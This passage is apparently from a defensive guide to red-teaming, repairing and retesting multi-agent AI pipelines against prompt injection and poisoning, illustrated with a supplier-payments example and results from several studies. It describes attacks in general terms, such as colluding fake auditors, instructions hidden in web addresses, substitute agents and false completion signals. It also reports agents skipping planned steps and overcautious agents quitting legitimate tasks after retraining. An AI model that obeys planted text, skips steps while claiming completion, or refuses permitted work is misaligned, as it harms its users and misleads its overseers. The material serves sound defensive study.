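Adding a check on the recipient didn't solve the problem. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to outside businesses, and the two together still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the retrieval pattern as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that advice.

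The detector also misses attacks when the agent's software puts memories straight into the model's input, because no tool call appears in the log. In one test with GPT-4.1, it flagged all 39 successful attacks that used a logged retrieval and none of the 57 that didn't. An owner can fix this by logging the software's retrievals as separate events. The false alarms would remain, so the pattern is better suited to investigating a known incident than to raising alarms.

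### When several sources agree

Hashes, signatures and ancestry can't show whether a supplier's claim is true. To check that, the pipeline has to compare the claim with another source, and the comparison helps only if the two sources are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong about a certificate. If their errors are independent and they can be wrong in only one way, the chance that at least two agree on the wrong answer is 2.8%. If all three copied the same press release, that chance is 10%, the same as the chance that a single source is wrong.

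Agreement among sources can mislead an agent if an attacker created those sources. In Microsoft Research's test, three false auditors vouched for one another, and the agent that checked with them disclosed private information. Voting among agents has a similar weakness. In one version of their attack, Bappy and colleagues replaced two of three parallel agents, which would have given the attacker a majority. Three genuine agents would probably also agree if they all read the same poisoned page.

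The pipeline should therefore count separate origins instead of matching statements. To judge whether two sources are independent, the owner can ask:

- Could the same person write to both?
- Did one of them get its information from the other?
- Did the pipeline find the second source through the first?

People often forget the last of these questions. An employee who receives an invoice with a new account number should call the phone number already on file, because a forger can put an accomplice's number on the invoice. Similarly, a pipeline that receives a certificate with a verification link should look up the issuing body separately.

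Independent sources can also disagree for innocent reasons. A supplier may have changed banks, making the old record wrong. The pipeline should therefore refer a mismatch to someone with authority over the fact, because software that always prefers the older record would leave such suppliers unpaid. Some facts have no independent source. Only the supplier knows its production schedule, so the valve buyer can compare a promised delivery date with past performance but can't verify it.

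### Checks at each handover

The three boundaries that Bappy and colleagues describe each need a different check when work passes between agents.

The software can make the extractor fill in a fixed record at the content boundary instead of writing free text. An account number may contain only the permitted characters, which removes most of the room for hidden instructions, though a false number in the right format will still pass. Each field also keeps a source label that no agent can edit, so the payments agent can see that the number came from a supplier's e-mail.

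To prove its identity, each agent can sign its messages with its own key, and the software verifies the signature every time, including after a retry. According to *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary of the six agencies' 2026 advice by the law firm A&O Shearman, each agent should have a distinct identity and systems should continuously authenticate agents' interactions. Signature checks stop an impostor that has no valid key, but they don't detect false information in messages signed by a genuine agent.

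At the delegation boundary, the software can compare the planned steps with the log. In one benchmark run that Bappy and colleagues examined, an agent planned four retrieval steps and then answered without performing any of them. This comparison would have caught the omission, but it can't show that an agent performed a step well or that the plan was sound.

Bappy and colleagues attacked a pipeline without these checks, so they didn't measure how much the checks would help. They showed that an ordinary evaluation can miss the problem. Every benchmark run they examined had received a perfect security score, although most contained exploitable failures.

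A check's effectiveness also depends on what it covers and where it runs. In a demonstration by Trail of Bits, an agent could ask a model to inspect text from the web, but the attack hid its instruction in the web address, which the check did not cover. Trail of Bits recommends putting checks in the software that coordinates the agents, since an attacker can manipulate an agent into misreporting its own security. That software can also block forbidden sequences, such as a web page's text leading directly to code execution.

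### Limits for when every check fails

Some poison will pass every check, and the damage then depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Kearns measured this by redesigning the medical application, in which agents write reports on hospital patients. Originally, one agent had access to all the data and tools. The redesign split the work among several agents, gave each access only to what it needed and had ordinary software enforce the limits. It also added the injection filter and other controls, so the results don't isolate the effect of the limits.

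| Attacker's goal | Attempts per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the task, such as disclosing data or misusing tools | 120 | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Within the task: changing the reported diagnosis | 80 | 58.8% | 40.0% |

The redesign stopped seven attacks that had misused tools in the original version. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call, but the software blocked it. False diagnoses were much harder to prevent because writing a diagnosis was part of the agents' job. When the attacker put the false information in a record's text field, the success rate fell only from 76.7% to 73.3%. Kearns grouped the attacks by goal only after the experiment, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between tool misuse and false diagnosis is large.

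The valve buyer could prevent its payments agent from leaking contracts and e-mail by removing the agent's access to them. The agent could still pay a false account, since paying accounts is its job, so the owner also needs to limit the payments it can make. Suppose the bank caps payments to new accounts at $5,000 a day in total, and staff discover any fraud within three days. The loss through new accounts then can't exceed $15,000, whichever model or filter failed. The limit has to be in the bank's or the firm's software, where an agent can't change it.

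Limits between agents matter too. ASD's ACSC describes a fictional support system in which an attacker takes over a scheduling component and, because nothing separates it from the billing and refund agents, reaches those as well. A July 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate also lists means to interrupt or halt an agent's operations. The red team can test the halt control by triggering it during a simulated fraud and recording which payments still go through.

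### How much testing these safeguards have had

Most proposed safeguards have little evidence behind them. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of the 660 links between safeguards and attacks in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 cases (fewer than 5% of all links), partial in 107 and limited in 139. A "strong" rating applies only under the conditions of each test.

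The research also concentrates on keeping poison out. Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 247 aim to prevent poisoning, 141 to detect it, 48 to limit the damage, 14 to repair corrupted data or components, and two to support recovery after an incident. These counts depend partly on judgement, as the two coders agreed on the type for only 69% of the safeguards they had both identified and classified. An untested safeguard may still work, but a pipeline's owner has to test it there to find out.

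The table gives a starting point for the valve buyer. The findings are examples of what its red team might report.

| Finding | Check | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a contract after approval, and the analyst used the new terms | Hash stored at approval, with signed revisions | Terms that were false when the employee approved them |
| A shipping tool's new description changed how agents made payments | Pinned version and description | Poison present at approval, and changes on the provider's server that leave the description alone |
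| The analyst believed a false clause in a newly uploaded document | Quarantine, then comparison with the signed contract | False claims about matters the contract doesn't cover |
| An agent saved a supplier's false claim, which affected a later payment | Recorded ancestry, with payments blocked if they rely on outside text | Notes that have lost their link to the source, and poor decisions that involve no blocked action |
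| The pipeline paid a forged invoice with a new account number | 24-hour hold and a call to the phone number on file | A dishonest employee at the supplier, or a hijacked phone line |
| Two websites made a false safety certificate seem genuine | Direct enquiry to the issuing body, found separately | A certificate that the issuer granted in error |
| The analyst dropped the extractor's warning | Warning and source fields that no agent can delete | Poison that the extractor never noticed |
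| A substitute agent answered after a failed call | Signed messages, verified on every retry | Stolen keys, and genuine agents that pass on false information |
| The buyer skipped its price check after a false completion signal | Comparison of the plan with the log before any order | Steps that the agent performed badly, or a plan that was already corrupted |
| The payments agent obeyed an instruction that had passed every filter | Approved accounts, payment caps and a way to halt the agent | Losses below the cap, and wrong amounts sent to approved accounts |

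## Fixing, retraining and testing again

Dozens of the successful attacks in a red team's report can exploit the same weakness, so the findings need sorting before anyone starts on repairs. Gavish describes how Google's security teams do this for Workspace, the company's office software. They reproduce each new finding, check whether it duplicates an old one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

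### From successful attacks to causes

To reproduce a finding, the team restores the saved copy of the pipeline with the same settings and runs the attack again. One failed rerun is weak evidence against the finding, because an attack that works 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. For such an attack, the team needs 14 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again. If the attack never succeeds again, the team should keep the finding open, since the original log still records a real failure.

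Two attacks have the same cause if one repair would stop both. An attack's wording and business setting are poor guides to its cause. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* grouped 1,433 winning attacks from a competition and found that essentially the same trick got a fake executive approval past an expense agent and made a supply agent order 50 times too much. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents, likewise found five recurring strategies among its most effective attacks through tool descriptions.

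The same technique can work for different reasons. A false claim of approval might work on the analyst because nobody separated outside text from company policy, and on the payments agent because it has no way to check approvals. The team should record both the technique and the component that should have stopped it. They can usually identify that component from the trace of each agent's inputs and outputs.

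The team can then rank the causes by damage and reach. In this example with invented figures, the expected loss is the product of the three columns before it.

| Cause | Successful attacks | Orders that read the source | Success per attempt | Loss per success | Expected loss per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst obeys text on suppliers' web pages | 41 | 20% | 30% | $3,000 | $180 |
| Agents save suppliers' claims to memory as facts | 8 | 50% | 10% | $10,000 | $500 |
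| Payments agent accepts account numbers from e-mail | 6 | 100% | 2% | $80,000 | $1,600 |

Counting attacks would put web pages first, mostly because they were easy to attack many times. The expected loss puts them last.

Each cause needs one named owner with the authority to change the faulty component. Assigning an owner is harder in a pipeline than in a single program, because the extractor team and the payments team may blame each other for a false account number.

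### Google's cycle of attacks and repairs

Repairs can take anywhere from minutes to months. Gavish writes that Google can respond to an urgent attack by changing settings, for example to block a text pattern, require the user's confirmation or forbid a certain sequence of tool calls. This is faster than retraining a model. But blocking a pattern stops only wording that somebody has already seen, so the owner should keep the finding open. The valve buyer could require a phone call for every new account number while it works on a lasting repair.

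For the slower repairs, Google generates variants of each new attack, then retrains its detection models on some of them and tests the models on the rest. It also revises the instructions of defences that use language models, and trains Gemini itself to ignore planted commands. Finally, it simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the new defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, with no loss of efficiency in routine work, but gives no figures for either claim.

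According to *PIPETTE*, developers commonly use a program to find attacks that work on a model, then train the model to resist them. It cites Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) as an example. That paper explains that some of Gemini's tools need untrusted data, where attackers can plant instructions that make the model mishandle a user's data or permissions.

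An outside test of a later model suggests that the problem persisted. In May 2026, *DTap* reported that indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40.4% against GPT-5.2 and 35.9% against GPT-5.4. The attacks were developed against GPT-5.1, so Gemini's higher rate isn't the result of attacks tuned to it. But they differ from Google's own attacks, so the rates don't show whether Gemini had improved since 2025. Google has since released Gemini 4.

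### When more attacks give a weaker defence

Retraining a model on successful attacks is mainly a job for its developer, or for an owner who runs an open model. In November 2026, *PIPETTE*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities, reported an experiment in which a larger collection of attacks often did not produce a stronger model.

The experiment began with two existing attack tools trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Yin, Geng and colleagues (*PISmith*, 2026) designed the second for attackers who can query a target but not look inside it. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer made twice as many attempts but broke 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working attacks.

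The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested the copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo. They used one fixed attack and two search programs that could revise their attack text about 250 times per case. None of these three attacks had appeared in training. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and with two ways of retraining. In imitation training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when no poison was present. In reinforcement training, it chooses its own actions and earns a reward if it completes the user's task without doing what the attacker wants.

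The table shows how many of the 40 cases were hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for a third collection, gathered with PIPETTE's own attack tool.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
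| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differ by only one or two cases. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the two results came from separate samples of 40.

PIPETTE's collection was the largest (8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B) and gave the best result in every row, so size is not harmful in itself. The researchers think the important difference is variety. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing it than by looking for another. Both older tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters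 or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of such rewordings may teach a model to resist one trick but leave it vulnerable to others.

To test this explanation, the researchers extracted the techniques from each growing collection of attacks and had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained attacks outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after the early rounds. PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and the paper does not claim that low variety is the only cause.

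The result is a reason to be careful with large attack counts. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a vendor that boasts of testing against thousands of successful attacks may have tested against the same one many times.

### How PIPETTE rewards variety

PIPETTE's attack tool gets an additional reward for techniques it has not used before. A language model first describes how each successful text redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software converts the descriptions into vectors and looks for 32 basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them. When the tool writes a new attack, another model judges how completely the known techniques explain it. The extra reward is

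S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and E runs from 0 (unexplained) to 1 (fully explained). A successful attack with E = 0.9 earns only 0.1, however unusual its wording. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the tool can't profit from writing nonsense. The software rebuilds the list of techniques every 25 rounds and keeps the old ones, which prevents the tool from returning to an earlier trick and collecting the reward again.

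The defending model learns to check, before each action, whether the latest data contains any attempt to give it instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Training also scores each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. The software calculates how probable the token would have been if the model had been told to ignore the planted text, and how probable if it had been told to obey it. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so it is positive for tokens that fit the user's task and negative for tokens that fit the attacker's.

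With the full method, the stronger of the two search programs had much less success. Each rate is the share of the 40 cases that the program broke within 248 attempts.

| Model | Before retraining | Earlier defence by training | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 92.5% (Instruction Hierarchy, already built into the model) | 10.0% |

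The improvements on the two larger models are too large to plausibly be due to chance. On Llama, Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE differ by only four cases. The researchers chose the 40 cases because fixed attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates describe known weak spots, not typical tasks. The search program used a small attacking model, and a stronger one might do better. AgentDyn and AgentDojo share some tools and attacker goals, so the test is less independent of the training than it would be with two unrelated benchmarks.

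All of these attacks used planted instructions. A forged invoice contains none, and paying an invoice serves the user's request, so both of PIPETTE's checks would probably let it through.

### Agents that give up too easily

Retraining can reduce hijackings simply by teaching an agent to stop doing its tasks. The next table shows how many of 97 AgentDojo tasks the models completed with no poison present.

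| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 39 |
| Imitation, RL-Hammer's attacks | 48 | 15 |
| Imitation, PISmith's attacks | 52 | 16 |
| Reinforcement, RL-Hammer's attacks | 53 | 29 |
| Reinforcement, PISmith's attacks | 59 | 25 |
| Full PIPETTE | 63 | 40 |

Imitation training looked like the better method when judged only by hijacked cases. But it left Llama able to finish fewer than half of the tasks it could do before, so it hardly counts as a repair.

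*PIPETTE* offers a likely explanation for each method's results. Imitation shows a model the right actions but gives no feedback when it departs from them, so the model may learn to quit whenever a document contains anything phrased as a command. Ordinary reinforcement training gives one score for the whole run, so an agent that ignores the planted text but stops before placing the order scores zero, the same as one that carries out the attack. PIPETTE's word-by-word scores are meant to show which mistake the agent made. Adding them raised Qwen3-4B's completed tasks from 59 to 63, a small gain that could be luck. Completion rates also can't distinguish an agent that gave up from one that made a mistake, so a team should read some of the failed runs.

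Filters can cause the same problem without any retraining. PromptGuard, a detection model, discards the entire document or tool result when it flags something. Against one fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, it kept the attack's success rate to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16% of users' tasks, compared with 32% with no defence. The PIPETTE version completed 58%. In the valve pipeline, a filter like this would discard a genuine invoice because of one suspicious line.

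### What a retest should contain

The retest needs three sets of runs.

The team should run the original attack on both the old version of the pipeline and the repaired one. If the attack now fails on the old version too, something else has changed, such as how the poison is delivered, and its failure on the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked.

Testers should also try new attacks that exploit the same cause with different wording, positions and sources. Someone who knows how the repair works should write some of them, and the people building the repair shouldn't see them beforehand. If the original attack fails but the new ones work, the repair is probably blocking the original wording without fixing the cause.

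Some clean tasks should contain legitimate requests from outsiders, such as a supplier asking the buyer to quote a reference number, because an overcautious agent is most likely to stop at these. The team should count refusals, unfinished tasks and requests for human help separately.

Small sets of clean tasks reveal only serious damage. If the pipeline completed 90% of orders before the repair, testing about 60 orders with each version would usually be enough to detect a fall to 70%, but detecting a fall to 85% would take nearly 700 with each. Running the same orders through both versions and reading every case where the results differ makes better use of a small sample.

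The owner should set the pass marks before the retest, because it's tempting to relax them after spending a month on the repair. The marks might be no successes in 60 new attacks and no more than two additional failures in 100 clean orders. After a pass, the owner adds the original attack and the best new ones to the fixed list of test attacks, so that later tests will show if a change has brought the weakness back.

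A repair can also create a new weakness. PIPETTE attacks the original model once and retrains it once, and the paper acknowledges that this can't reveal faults that only the retrained model has. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red avoids this limit by letting the attacker and defender improve together. A red team without such a system can set aside a day or two for unrestricted attacks on the repaired pipeline.

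### What should trigger a new test

A test result describes one version of a pipeline. The owner should repeat at least part of the test after any of these events:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new source | That source, with planted instructions and with false facts, through every agent that depends on it |
| A new or changed tool | Its description and its results separately, and any change in how agents use their other tools |
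| A new model or model setting | The whole fixed list and the clean tasks, then adaptive attacks on the most important sources |
| A new permission | Every source upstream of the agent that received it |
| An incident | The attack itself, variants of it, and other agents that might have the same weakness |

The risk of a new permission is easy to underestimate because the agent's behavior may not change. Suppose the analyst sometimes obeys text on web pages, and the owner hasn't fixed this because the analyst can only write comparisons. If the owner later lets the analyst send e-mail, an attacker could use the same weakness to leak contracts. The team should therefore rank its unfixed findings again whenever an agent gains a permission.

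Model changes need a broad test because upgrades don't always make an agent more resistant to poisoning. Mistral's newer large model, for example, was no better at resisting poisoned tool descriptions. Providers also sometimes make changes without notice, such as altering a default setting. The owner can detect these changes by recording the exact model version and settings in the daily logs.

A pipeline that never changes still needs new tests, because attackers learn new methods. Google's teams reproduce newly published attacks to see whether their products are affected. Drawing on the competition with more than 250,000 attempts, CAISI calls security evaluations "a continuously moving target".

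### What standards require

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first risk is hijacking of an agent's goal, and others include misuse of tools, supply chains, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another. The list is useful for finding gaps in a testing program, but it doesn't specify how often to test.

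NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop standards. At launch, the initiative had no testing requirements of its own. NIST's general control catalogue includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, but each organisation sets the frequency.

Financial regulation is more specific. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected institutions to undergo a live test at least every three years, and lets regulators change the interval. Three years is far too long to leave a pipeline untested when its models may change several times a year.

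Owners therefore have to choose their own schedule. The valve buyer might run the fixed list and the clean tasks on a copy every week, since this costs little. It might also test after each event in the table. It could add tests with an automated adaptive attacker every quarter and with human attackers once a year. These intervals are a matter of judgement. If two quarterly tests in a row find serious new weaknesses, the owner should test more often.
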